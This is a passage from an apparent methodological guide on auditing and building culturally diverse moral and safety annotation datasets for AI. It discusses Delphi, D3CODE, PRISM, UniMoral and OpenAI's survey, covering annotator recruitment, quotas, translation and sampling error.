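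Delphi's answers to the first questionnaire gave the most weight to autonomy, then divinity, then community. Its answers to the second ranked care and fairness above authority, loyalty and purity. The third measures two parts of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good. Delphi's answers agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, but with none that justified harming some people for the greater good.

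Earlier research had linked parts of this profile to younger Americans, more educated people and liberals. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's morality tends to resemble that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kinds of people who provided most of the labels.

The match is plausible but loose. No group of people answered the adapted questions, so the comparison relies on studies that used different wording and scoring. Nobody recorded the annotators' politics, so the researchers inferred a liberal lean from general studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform used to recruit workers for the source datasets. "Young" is also imprecise, since only 27 percent of the Social Chemistry workers were in their twenties, while 39 percent were in their thirties.

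Some of Delphi's answers don't fit the profile. Fraser and colleagues entered the five stories about harmless but offensive acts, such as the family that eats its dead dog, and Delphi labeled all five acts wrong, although the university students in Philadelphia had accepted most of them. Delphi also labeled as wrong 11 of 16 breaches of convention that people had rated as hardly wrong, including covering a Caesar salad in ketchup. It may simply have learned to label odd behavior as wrong.

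The test can't show how much of the profile came from the annotators, because Delphi was built on a language model already trained on a large amount of other text. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to train the same model on labels from another country and give both versions the same questionnaires.

Even a label marked "United States" would hide a lot of disagreement. An early version of Delphi classified the input "Aborting a baby" as murder, and a later version classified it as acceptable. Neither answer could represent the country, because in a 2021 poll cited by Fraser and colleagues, 59 percent of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39 percent wanted it illegal in all or most cases.

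### What the published version of Delphi changed

The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), still uses a Norm Bank of 1.7 million judgments, but describes the annotators much more specifically, as primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

| Topic | Earlier version | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
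| What Delphi predicts | "people's ethical judgments" | "the moral judgements of US participants" |
| What the Norm Bank represents | "people's morality and ethics" | "particular participants' moral judgements" |
| What Delphi does 92.8% of the time on new examples | Predicts "the correct judgment" | Matches the crowdworkers' labels |

The last change matters most to readers of accuracy scores. Delphi's test examples came from the same sources as its training examples, so a high score shows that it learned to predict labels from this pool. Suppose each label is either "acceptable" or "wrong", and people in country B would reverse a fifth of them. If Delphi's errors are unrelated to which labels B would reverse, it would match B's labels about 76 percent of the time (0.928 × 0.8 + 0.072 × 0.2), while its published score would still be 92.8 percent.

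The journal version also has a section on Delphi's limited cultural awareness. Delphi called greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, so it had picked up some local customs. But it called eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive.

The team tested Delphi for bias on about 8,000 statements that applied human rights to different groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of them, most often those about poor or homeless people and people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East. It rejected only 0.2 percent when the statements said that people *should* have the right, so some of the errors may have come from treating the original statements as descriptions of the world. The team then trained an improved model, Delphi+, on new crowdsourced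 judgments about questions that Delphi had answered wrongly in its public demo. Delphi+ rejected 0.7 percent of the original statements.

The second attempt combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Such rules set a minimum standard, much as human rights do, but a model can't learn from them what people in India think about eating with the left hand. Jiang and colleagues leave including more cultures to future work.

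### Company datasets and outsourced labor

Companies that build chatbots also collect preference data, in which annotators compare a model's answers and choose the better one. Saakyan and colleagues say that safety and preference datasets typically lack geographic diversity. They cite three examples from 2022, two from Anthropic and one from DeepMind. They name PRISM, a set of chatbot conversations rated by people in many countries, as an exception.

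"Homogeneous" is too vague for an audit because it could describe a pool of Americans or a pool of Filipinos. None of the three company datasets is among the eight that met the survey's requirement to report both demographic and geographic information with the ratings. Smart and colleagues say reliable estimates are hard to find because statistics about annotators are often proprietary.

Smart and colleagues also state that most annotation workers live in the Global South. Their claim covers the whole industry, including people who label photographs or transcribe recordings, so it is compatible with the American pool behind Delphi. A company can employ thousands of people in Asia or Africa and still get its moral labels from Americans.

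Hiring people in Asia or Africa to give the moral labels wouldn't necessarily remove the skew either. Outsourcing firms in low-wage countries handle much of this work, but instructions written by a client in the United States can still exclude local moral views, as in the son's case.

For *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese and had native speakers label them. Annotators who found moral content in a tweet chose one to three of ten categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and their opposites. Honor was not a category, so even a native speaker who thought a Persian tweet was about a family's honor would have had to label it as something like loyalty or purity.

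Quality checks can also remove local opinions. Developers often mix in test questions with known answers and dismiss annotators who miss too many. Suppose the test includes a case like that of the son who refuses his father's choice of wife, and the developer's answer is "not wrong". In B, 80 percent of annotators condemn the son. If the check removes a share *r* of them and keeps everyone who sides with him, the share of remaining annotators who condemn him is

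0.8(1 − *r*) / [0.8(1 − *r*) + 0.2].

If the check removes half of those who condemn the son, the recorded share who condemn him falls from 80 to 67 percent. If it removes more than three quarters, the majority in B appears to side with the son. The remaining annotators all live in B, so a table of nationalities wouldn't reveal the problem. Test questions with factual answers, such as who chose the wife, are much safer because they check whether an annotator read the item, not what the annotator values.

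Items from another country can cause a similar problem. If an annotator in country B reads an American's complaint about a wedding guest, she may judge the guest by her own standards or guess what Americans would expect. In the second case, her label is a perceived-community judgment about a community she doesn't belong to, so it doesn't add B's view to the dataset.

### A survey of safety datasets

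Saakyan and colleagues looked for safety datasets that would let researchers study culture and demographics together. They followed the citations of prominent dataset papers and searched major conferences for the words "culture", "dataset" and "safety", which produced 1,062 records. Only eight datasets reported both demographic information, such as age and gender, and geographic information about their raters.

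Eight is a very small number for a search that found 1,062 papers, but it doesn't mean that fewer than 1 percent of safety datasets report both. A keyword search also finds papers with no human ratings, so the eight should be compared with the number of rated safety datasets among the 1,062.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Annotators | Countries | Balanced ratings of the same items across countries? |
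|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Offensive text | 4,300 | 10 or more | Yes |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | 1,400 | 8 | Yes |
| CREHate | Toxic text | 1,000 | 5 | Yes |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 2 | Yes |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,300 | 10 or more | No |
| DIVE | Generated images | 636 | 2 of residence, 10 or more of birth | No |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10 or more | No |
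| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 10 or more | No |

According to the paper's text, only three datasets cover more than ten countries, but its comparison table marks five with "10+". The higher count overstates how broad the coverage is, because 97 percent of the annotators in NLPositionality belonged to a single cultural zone. D3CODE is the only dataset of the eight that combines ten or more countries with a crossed design.

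None of the eight recruited annotators by culture and demographics at the same time, so apparent differences between countries could reflect differences in age. For example, if country A's annotators are mostly students and country B's are mostly middle-aged, B's annotators might find more content offensive because of their country, their age or both. Researchers can adjust for age afterward, but only if the pool includes enough older people from A and younger people from B.

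Saakyan and colleagues found that the pools also include few annotators from two parts of the Inglehart-Welzel map: societies that combine traditional values with self-expression values, and societies that combine secular values with survival values. A dataset could include annotators from a dozen countries and still have none from either group.

All eight datasets concern offensive text, chatbot conversations, images or harmful topics. Unlike the Norm Bank, they don't include verdicts on everyday acts such as lying to a friend, so a developer shouldn't assume that they show how annotators in different countries would judge the son and his father. The search may have missed moral datasets because it used the word "safety".

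A dataset that covers several languages may have only one or two annotators for each. In MFTCXplain, two people labeled each Portuguese tweet, while English, Italian and Persian had one annotator each. The tweets labeled "authority" contain 3,329 words in Persian and 194 in Italian. This gap might reflect a difference between the two cultures, but it could also come from differences in the tweets or from the two annotators' habits. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't calculate agreement for the three languages with one annotator. They discussed the labels with the annotators instead, which can catch misunderstandings but doesn't show how other Persian speakers would have labeled the same tweets.

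### A checklist for auditing a dataset

These questions apply to any dataset of moral or safety labels. The first place to look for answers is the paper that introduced the dataset, including its appendices. Missing answers are also worth recording.

1. Where do the annotators live, and how long have they lived there? Social Chemistry reports years spent in the United States, which is more useful than current location alone.
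2. Where were they born? DIVE's annotators lived in two countries but were born in at least ten. Only two of the eight datasets in the survey report birth, residence and nationality together.
3. What is their first language, and in which language did they read the items? In a country where mainly graduates read English, an English task will mostly recruit graduates.
4. Which platform or firm recruited them? Research that Fraser and colleagues cite found that American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger, more educated and more liberal than the general population, and have lower incomes.
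5. Who wrote the instructions, and can outsiders read them in full? Look for definitions that rule out a moral concern and for lists of categories that omit one.
6. Whom did the developer exclude, and why? Social Chemistry's workers passed an extensive qualification process, but the demographic summary describes only those who took part. If a developer removed 5 percent of annotators in one country and 40 percent in another, check whether the test questions asked for moral opinions.
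7. Did the developer release each person's answer, with a code for the annotator and one for the item? All eight datasets in the survey did so, although NLPositionality identifies sessions instead of people. With individual answers, an auditor can recalculate the labels for one country or age group. The Norm Bank pairs each situation with a single judgment, so nobody can use it alone to find out what the few Social Chemistry workers who were newer to the United States thought.

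## Recruiting annotators across countries

Most of the labels in the Norm Bank came from people living in the United States. Of the eight safety datasets in the survey, only D3CODE both covers ten or more countries and balances each item's ratings by where the annotators live. This makes it the most useful example for a developer recruiting a new pool. Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped the countries into eight regions, and asked people to rate how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were. At least three people from each region rated every comment, so each comment received at least 24 ratings.

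### Country, zone, region or community

The developer first has to decide which groups to recruit. Grouping by country is usually safest, since panels already record where their members live. The developer can also merge countries into larger groups later, but can't split a larger group without knowing each person's country.

Recruiting by region takes fewer people but hides differences between countries. D3CODE's "Indian Cultural Sphere" consists of India and Singapore, and 80 percent of its annotators live in India. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the same 4,309 people and found that country explained 2.9 percent of the variance in ratings and region only 0.7 percent. Individual differences explained 39.5 percent, so even country poorly predicts how a particular annotator will answer.

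Cultural zones and quadrants group countries by their values instead of their location. Saakyan and colleagues recommend quotas for each quadrant of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which would force developers to recruit from the two quadrants that existing annotator pools neglect. However, they warn that one quadrant can contain zones as different as the Confucian and Orthodox European, whose annotators may disagree a great deal.

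A self-identified community comes closest to what a culture-conditioned label is meant to describe. But panels seldom let developers search for people by community, and some questions about identity are risky for annotators to answer. Davani and colleagues set no quota for non-binary people because disclosing this is unsafe in many countries, and they didn't ask about sexual orientation. A workable compromise is to recruit by country and let people describe their community in their own words. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, did this for ethnicity and religion because no fixed list fits every part of the world, but they then had to sort the answers into categories by hand.

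### Quotas within each country

Davani and colleagues set age and gender quotas by region. Men, women and people aged 18 to 30 could each make up at most 60 percent of a region's annotators. At least 15 percent had to be 50 or older, because older people use crowd platforms less but are affected by the technology just as much. The team missed this last target in sub-Saharan Africa (10 percent) and Latin America (13 percent).

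A region can meet all these quotas while its countries remain very different, as happened in the region the team called the Sinosphere.

| Country | Annotators | Aged 18–30 | Aged 30–50 | Aged 50+ | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 176 | 14% | 67% | 19% | 38% |
| Japan | 100 | 13% | 38% | 49% | 70% |
| South Korea | 43 | 28% | 49% | 23% | 58% |
| Vietnam | 221 | 72% | 24% | 5% | 54% |
| Whole region | 540 | 39% | 42% | 19% | 52% |

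In this dataset, most annotators from Vietnam are young and half of those from Japan are over 50, so comparing the two countries also means comparing different age groups. Age quotas within each country would have prevented this.

Each additional quota multiplies the number of groups to fill. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI-generated images, combined two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities into 30 groups and recruited 637 people, or about 21 per group. The same scheme in 20 countries would have 600 groups, many of which would make little sense, such as those for "Latinx" annotators in Japan. Ethnicity is also a poor substitute for country, since a person of South Asian ethnicity may have grown up in London or Lahore.

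*DICES Dataset* (2023) describes how hard it is to keep demographic groups of annotators equal in size, even in one country. For one of its two sets of chatbot conversations, the team wanted ten Americans in each of 12 combinations of age and race. They recruited 123 people but removed 19 for poor work, which left 104 people, of whom 49 were from Generation Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were older. An even split would have put about 35 in each age group.

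Another option is to match each country's sample to its census. Kirk and colleagues did this for the United Kingdom and the United States, the only countries where their recruitment platform, Prolific, offered such samples. Each sample needed at least 300 people, which skewed the pool of 1,500 participants toward two countries that AI research already overrepresents. Elsewhere, the team ran 33 separate country studies and set their sizes so that each world region had a similar number of participants. Without those limits, the countries with the most active Prolific users would have dominated.

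### Where to find annotators

Developers can hire an annotation firm, post the task on a crowd platform or buy access to a survey panel. Annotation firms have experienced workers, which helps with complicated instructions. But Davani and colleagues point out that training and experience may change how people judge, and that most annotation platforms cover relatively few cultures. They used an online survey panel instead.

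The researchers still had to choose countries partly by where the panel had members, and they found only 43 people in South Korea and 57 in Qatar, short of their target of 100 per country. They had also planned to include Eastern Europe but stopped because of Russia's war in Ukraine. Prolific is similarly limited, since its workers outside the United States and the United Kingdom are mostly in Europe and North America.

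Everyone in these sources chose to sign up for online tasks. To reach other people, a developer would have to recruit in person or by telephone, as many social surveys do. That costs much more, but a developer could recruit a small sample this way in two or three countries to measure how far the panel's answers differ from those of people who never join panels.

### The English screen

Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported that they read and write English very well. They wanted to reproduce the common practice of asking annotators around the world to label English text for developers. Using the same comments in every country also means that no difference in the labels can come from translation.

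Fluent English speakers on an online panel may be among the least typical people in their countries. Suppose that 20 percent of people in country B think a son may refuse the wife his father has chosen. If a tenth of the population speaks fluent English, 56 percent of them might side with the son, compared with 16 percent of everyone else (0.1 × 0.56 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.20). An English-language task would then give B a majority label of "acceptable", although 80 percent of people there disagree.

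Nobody has measured this bias for D3CODE, but it could be large. Haidt and his coauthors compared students with poorer adults in Brazil and the United States and found a bigger gap between classes than between countries. The English screen is also probably more selective in some countries than in others, since English is an official language in Nigeria and Ghana but not in Japan or Brazil. Some differences between countries in the data may therefore come from who could take part.

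### Pay

D3CODE paid annotators more than the going rate for such work in their own country and followed local minimum-wage rules. Kirk and colleagues paid everyone £9 an hour, or about £10.50 for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

Paying annotators at local rates makes it cheaper to recruit many people in poorer countries, but annotators then earn different amounts for the same work. It also gives people a reason to claim they come from a richer country, and false claims already make recorded nationality unreliable. A flat rate avoids both problems. However, it may make the task unusually attractive in poorer countries, which could draw in people who don't normally do crowd work as well as people who lie about where they live. A flat rate is probably better if the developer can afford it and can verify location.

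### Attention checks

Each D3CODE annotator saw 40 comments, including five that the researchers had unanimously judged inoffensive, such as "Don't be so hard on yourself. Your life will go on." The researchers excluded anyone who rated any of the five as offensive.

This test works very well against people who click at random. Their chance of picking the right one of five answers on all five checks is (1/5)⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But the test can also remove attentive people who take offense more easily. If careful annotators in country A find each check comment slightly offensive 2 percent of the time, the test removes about 10 percent of them (1 − 0.98⁵). If the figure in country B is 5 percent, it removes about 23 percent. The remaining annotators would make country B look more tolerant than it is. Some people may dislike one of the check comments for political reasons, because it mentioned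 a rebuttal in the *New York Times* by Iran's ambassador to the United Nations.

A factual question, such as who wrote the rebuttal, would be safer. Davani and colleagues also removed people who worked unusually fast or slowly. A single time limit could exclude people who read English slowly, so it is safer to set the limit by country.

### Recording where annotators come from

D3CODE records where each annotator lives but not where they were born. This matters most for its "Arab Culture" region, where 291 of the 516 annotators live in Qatar or the United Arab Emirates. Most residents of those two countries are foreigners, many from South Asia, and screening for English may well favor them. Some of the answers recorded as Arab may therefore come from Indian or Filipino annotators. Asking for country of birth and country of longest residence would take each annotator a few seconds.

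Information about annotators' values is also worth collecting. D3CODE's annotators completed the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and those who scored one point higher on care than their country's average gave ratings about 0.14 points higher. The country's average care score didn't have a significant effect. But detailed records make it easier to identify people, especially in a group as small as the 43 South Koreans, so the developer should publish age ranges instead of exact ages and leave out any answer that could endanger someone.

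### How D3CODE's regions differed

Average offensiveness scores, on a scale starting at 0, were highest in the Arab region (1.19) and Latin America (1.13) and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or social status, one at a time. Regional differences were somewhat smaller, but still significant, among the half of annotators who had received a definition of "extremely offensive" language.

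The Chinese sample had a large influence on these results. Its average score was below 0.6, far lower than any other country's, and two thirds of its members were aged 30 to 50. The team tested whether people in countries culturally similar to the United States gave lower scores, and the result was significant only when they excluded the 176 people from China, who make up 4 percent of the pool. The low scores may reflect Chinese norms about language or just an unusual sample, and only a second Chinese sample could show which.

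To measure how united each region was, Davani and colleagues calculated

ratio = agreement within the region / agreement between the region and everyone else.

A ratio above 1 means that a region's annotators agree with each other more than with outsiders.

| Region | Agreement within region | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
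| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab Culture | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The ratios can make the regions look more united than they are. Even an agreement score of 0.14 is very low on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was low partly because the team chose half the comments from those likely to divide people. It is still hard to speak of one regional view, particularly in the Sinosphere, where annotators agreed with outsiders as much as with each other. Grouping people by their answers to the moral questionnaire produced both the most united group (a ratio of 1.46) and the least united (0.75).

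The regions disagreed most about comments that named social groups, such as Muslims or transgender people. The standard deviation of the eight regions' majority votes averaged 0.47 for these comments, 0.41 for comments chosen to be divisive, and 0.31 for comments with moral sentiment, such as praise for loyalty. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably spend more of it on items about social groups than on general moral statements.

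These figures include a lot of chance disagreement, because some regional verdicts came from only three people. Suppose 30 percent of people in every region find a comment offensive. A majority of three annotators will call it offensive 22 percent of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). With three annotators in each of the eight regions, the chance that at least one region's majority calls it offensive is about 86 percent (1 − 0.784⁸), even though the regions don't differ. Comments about social groups may also divide people within each region more, which would produce more chance disagreement between regions.

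### Who answers "I do not understand"

Annotators could answer "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose this for about 6 percent of comments, compared with 4 percent in the Indian region, 3 percent in the Arab region and Latin America, and 2 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. The first three regions have by far the most native English speakers, so one would expect them to have the lowest rates if the English text were the main obstacle.

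Native speakers may be more likely to notice that a comment depends on slang or on an earlier message they can't see. Annotators elsewhere may guess because they worry that admitting confusion will cost them their pay or make their English look poor. Guessing is consistent with the results from the Sinosphere, where annotators rarely said they were confused and agreement was lowest, but not with those from sub-Saharan Africa, where they said so just as rarely and agreement was among the highest. Women said they were confused more often than men (5 percent compared with 3), so willingness to admit confusion may matter as much as language.

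The researchers removed "I do not understand" answers before their main analysis. If some annotators admit confusion while others guess, this step leaves the guesses in the data. A developer can check for guessing by asking annotators to briefly explain some of the comments. The instructions should also state that answering "I do not understand" never reduces pay.

### OpenAI's worldwide survey

AI companies have started to run surveys of this kind themselves. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers to sensitive questions. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A model that ranked the answers according to the Spec agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI changed parts of the Spec in response.

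About a third of the participants lived in the United States, so the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each. Everyone had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. This is a sensible improvement on D3CODE, because people can often read a second language more easily than they can argue in it. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria introduced selection bias.

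The company looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, so the survey is more useful for global labels than for culture-conditioned ones. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides data from the same participants, who had also rated criteria for a good answer. About 17 people rated the criteria for each question, fewer than one per country. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full dataset includes a criterion that the answer should explain the Islamic context. The shorter version, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria per question, leaves that criterion out. Hitzig and colleagues say that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the pool.

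They also tested the criteria on 297 new people from 31 countries. A little over 60 percent of the time, scores based on the criteria correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was about the same for returning participants, so the criteria carried over to new volunteers. But there were fewer than ten new people per country on average, too few to tell whether the criteria carried over to any particular country.

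### How many annotators to recruit

The projects distributed their annotators in very different ways.

| Project | Where the annotators were | People judging each item |
|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | 21 countries | At least 24, three per region |
| DICES, first set | United States and India | 60 to 70 |
| DICES, second set | United States | 104 |
| PRISM | Born in 75 countries | 1, who rated their own conversation |
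| OpenAI | 19 countries | About 17 |

PRISM shows what people around the world want to discuss with a chatbot, but it can't show whether two countries would judge the same answer differently. DICES can estimate opinion on each conversation much more precisely, but in only one or two countries. To compare many countries on individual items, a developer needs D3CODE's range of countries and more people in each.

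If *n* randomly chosen people answer a yes-or-no question and half say yes, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). The table shows this margin and the cost of having annotators in 20 countries judge 1,000 items.

| Annotators per country for each item | Margin for one country | Margin for the gap between two countries | Total ratings | People needed at 40 items each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
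| 10 | ±31 points | ±44 points | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| 30 | ±18 points | ±25 points | 600,000 | 15,000 |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |

Thirty annotators per country are enough to tell a country where 20 percent support the son from one where nearly everyone does, but not to tell 45 percent from 55 percent. When opinion is that close, a majority label will depend largely on who happened to be in the sample.

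The plan would cost more than the table suggests. If five of the 40 items are attention checks, 600,000 usable ratings require about 17,100 people. If the developer also removes 15 percent of the annotators, as DICES did in its second set, it needs to recruit about 20,200. At D3CODE's median of 13 minutes and PRISM's £9 an hour, paying them would cost roughly £39,000 before platform fees. A large company could afford that, but it may not be able to find enough people. The plan needs about 1,000 people in each country, and D3CODE's largest national sample was 444, in India.

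The developer could recruit fewer people by having the same 30 people in each country judge all 1,000 items over many sessions. The project would then need only 600 people. The margin of error for any one item would stay the same, but the errors would no longer be independent across items. If the 30 people in country B happened to be unusually strict, all 1,000 of that country's labels would be too strict.

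It may be better to collect ratings in two rounds. Ten people per country first judge every item, which takes 200,000 ratings. The developer then adds 20 people per country for the 200 items that seem most divided, which takes another 80,000. The total is less than half of the 600,000 ratings needed if 30 people per country judged every item. However, the first round can miss some divided items, because ten people will sometimes agree by chance on an item that divides their country. Saakyan and colleagues suggest that a trained language model could also help choose which items get more annotators.

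None of these calculations corrects for a biased panel. In the English screen example, a panel of 100 fluent English speakers in B would show about 56 percent support for the son, give or take 10 points. A panel of 1,000 would narrow the margin to 3 points, but the true figure would still be 20 percent. Once a country has 30 or so annotators per item, additional money is probably better spent on translating the items and finding people who don't speak English.

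## Choosing the situations, languages and answer options

Recruiting people in 20 countries doesn't help much if every item assumes life in one of them. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) presents UniMoral, a set of moral dilemmas with judgments from speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. It grew out of 16 classic dilemmas from psychology. In one, a school board can fund either a program for gifted students or one for students with special needs. An annotator in a country where a ministry makes such decisions can still answer, but she is judging an institution she has never dealt with. None of the 16 is about a forbidden food, an insult or a parent's say over a marriage.

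Suppose annotators in countries A and B disagree on 5 percent of the items written in A but on 30 percent of those written in B, because writers in B think of family duties that writers in A overlook. A dataset with only A's items would show 95 percent agreement, and the developer might conclude that global labels are nearly always enough. If half the items came from B, agreement would fall to 82.5 percent. Hiring more annotators in B to label only A's items would make the 95 percent figure more precise, but it would not make up for the missing items.

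In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) compared 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum with 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Both sets involved authority, but the Reddit dilemmas were mostly about families and the Chinese ones about institutions. The researchers predicted the verdicts better when they treated authority in the family and authority in society as separate concerns. A developer who compared the two sets of verdicts on authority would largely be comparing verdicts about parents with verdicts about employers and officials. This difference may reflect the use of a web forum and edited test questions more than it reflects the two countries, but it would distort the comparison either way.

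### UniMoral's translated dilemmas

UniMoral's judgments come from speakers of six languages, but its dilemmas were all first written in English. Kumar and Jurgens had a language model write variations on the 16 classic dilemmas. They also had a model rewrite Reddit posts as dilemmas with two possible actions. Software then translated everything into the other five languages, and people checked the translations. In each language, three annotators judged each of 488 scenarios. This is a crossed design, provided that translation did not change the dilemmas.

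One example in the paper shows how translation can change a scenario. A police officer named Kevin has to arrest his cousin on weak evidence. Chinese has different words for different kinds of cousin. The translated scenario uses a word for an older cousin on the father's side, in Kevin's own family line, while the answer options use a word for cousins through the mother or the father's sister. This could affect the verdict in a dilemma about family loyalty. The second option in English is to delay the arrest and investigate further, but the Chinese version leaves out this action and mentions only its risks. Kevin also keeps his English name, so annotators in China may wonder whether to judge him by Chinese or American standards. The team may have corrected some of these errors before annotators saw the text.

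Translating the text back into English would reveal the missing action but not the confusion about cousins, because both Chinese words translate as "cousin". A bilingual reader who knows what the dilemma is meant to test is more likely to notice the confusion.

| How the developer gets the items | Do all countries judge the same items? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Writes them in one country and translates them | Yes | Misses situations that matter elsewhere |
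| Has each country write and judge its own | No | Differences may come from the items |
| Has each country write some and translates them all | Yes | Some items lose their meaning abroad |

The third approach is usually the best. A set of 1,000 items for 20 countries could include 50 from each, which takes no more ratings than 1,000 items from one country. Translators may be harder to find, since fewer people translate from Korean into Arabic than from English into Arabic. If annotators abroad can't make sense of an item even with a short explanation, the developer can use it only in the country it came from.

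### Why language is not culture

Language is a poor substitute for culture, even when the translation is perfect. Kumar and Jurgens timed their studies to reach people in regions where each language is common, but a Spanish speaker may come from Madrid or Mexico City. With three annotators per scenario, the majority verdict in Spanish could depend on whether two of them come from Madrid or from Mexico City. Nationality is a poor substitute too, because Singaporeans grow up with different languages and religions. A label should therefore record the annotator's country and community as well as the language of the item.

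The same person can also give different verdicts in different languages. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which bilingual people judged dilemmas differently in a foreign language and were often more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. An annotator who reads about the son and his father in English may judge the case differently than she would in her first language. This effect could have influenced D3CODE's ratings, since all the annotators read the comments in English.

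A chatbot also doesn't adopt a community's values when someone writes to it in that community's language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models' answers in six languages with the majority verdicts of each language's own speakers in UniMoral. The models matched English speakers best, scoring 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

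Farid and colleagues argue that translation can't explain the English advantage because annotators judged the dilemmas in their own languages. But software translated the dilemmas into every language except English, so bad translations could still have lowered the other scores. The Hindi result may not reflect values at all, because a model that always picked the same option would score about 0.33 if annotators split evenly between the two options.

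Li and colleagues separately varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the model's reasoning. On the Reddit dilemmas, switching the reasoning between English and Chinese changed the share of people a model judged to be in the wrong by 7.2 percentage points on average, while switching the language of the dilemma changed it by 3.5 points. The models were generally more lenient in Chinese but ranked moral concerns in nearly the same order. A developer who asks a model for verdicts in Chinese will therefore get different ones, but has little reason to think they match those people in China would give.

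### Letting community members choose the situations

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, let participants choose which situations to judge. For their dataset, Re3Culture, they recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, including over 150 in each country. They used local annotation firms because Prolific had only dozens of members in China and Singapore. Participants needed lasting ties to the community, which the team judged from a combination of facts such as nationality, length of residence, first language and family background.

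The team gathered candidate questions from chatbot logs and earlier datasets. Language models then removed questions that were purely factual, unrealistic or unlikely to divide cultures. Participants rated each remaining question on how important it was in their culture, how differently other cultures would answer it, and how likely it was to come up in real life. They answered only the questions they rated 4 or higher on all three.

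The four communities chose similar broad topics, including family, education and work. Religion's share of the choices was about 2 percentage points above the four-country average in Singapore, and family's share was about 1 point above it in China. Within some topics, the communities also chose different situations. For example, people in two countries might both choose traditions but have different traditions in mind. A developer who sets quotas only for broad topics could miss these differences.

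This method is good at finding situations that matter locally, but it can't show how often countries disagree, because participants looked for questions on which their culture was distinctive. They also chose different questions, so much of the dataset doesn't compare answers to the same question across all countries. And because language models screened the candidates first, participants never saw the culturally important situations that the models screened out. A developer could fix the last two problems by letting participants propose their own situations and then giving participants in every country the same set.

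### Values on a questionnaire and in a concrete case

Re3Culture suggests that inferring annotators' verdicts from a single values questionnaire works poorly, though it would be much cheaper than collecting each verdict. Participants completed a 21-statement questionnaire that measures ten basic values, including tradition, conformity and self-direction. For each situation, they also ranked the values that mattered to their answer. A language model matched these values to the ten on the questionnaire, and the researchers checked whether each pair of values came in the same order in the questionnaire results.

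It did so about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The true link is probably somewhat stronger, because the questionnaire has only about two statements per value and the language model will have matched some values wrongly. Both problems push the result toward 50 percent. Other people's questionnaires did worse if their answers were less like the participant's own, so the profiles contain some information, but far too little to label individual items.

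People's priorities depend on the topic. On questions about law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity an average weight of 0.20 and self-direction 0.15. On questions about personal life choices, the weights were 0.12 and 0.36. A son who refuses his father's choice of wife is making a personal life choice, but he is also defying his family. An annotator who values both self-direction and conformity could approve or disapprove of his refusal, so the developer has to ask about the case itself.

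The questionnaires also showed an average gap of 0.306 between demographic groups in the same culture, close to the gap of 0.354 between cultures. This is a good argument for recruiting people of different ages, regions and ethnic groups. However, all four countries are in Asia and three share a Confucian heritage, so a comparison that included Egypt or Sweden might show larger gaps between cultures.

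The other reason is that demographic groups are smaller than national samples, which makes their averages less reliable. Suppose individual scores typically vary by one point. Even if two groups held identical values, their averages would differ by about 0.21 points with 30 people in each, but only about 0.09 with 150. Chance therefore inflates the gap within countries more than the gap between them. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap within countries, because random subsets of a national sample resembled the full sample more closely than demographic groups did.

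### What people think and what they say others think

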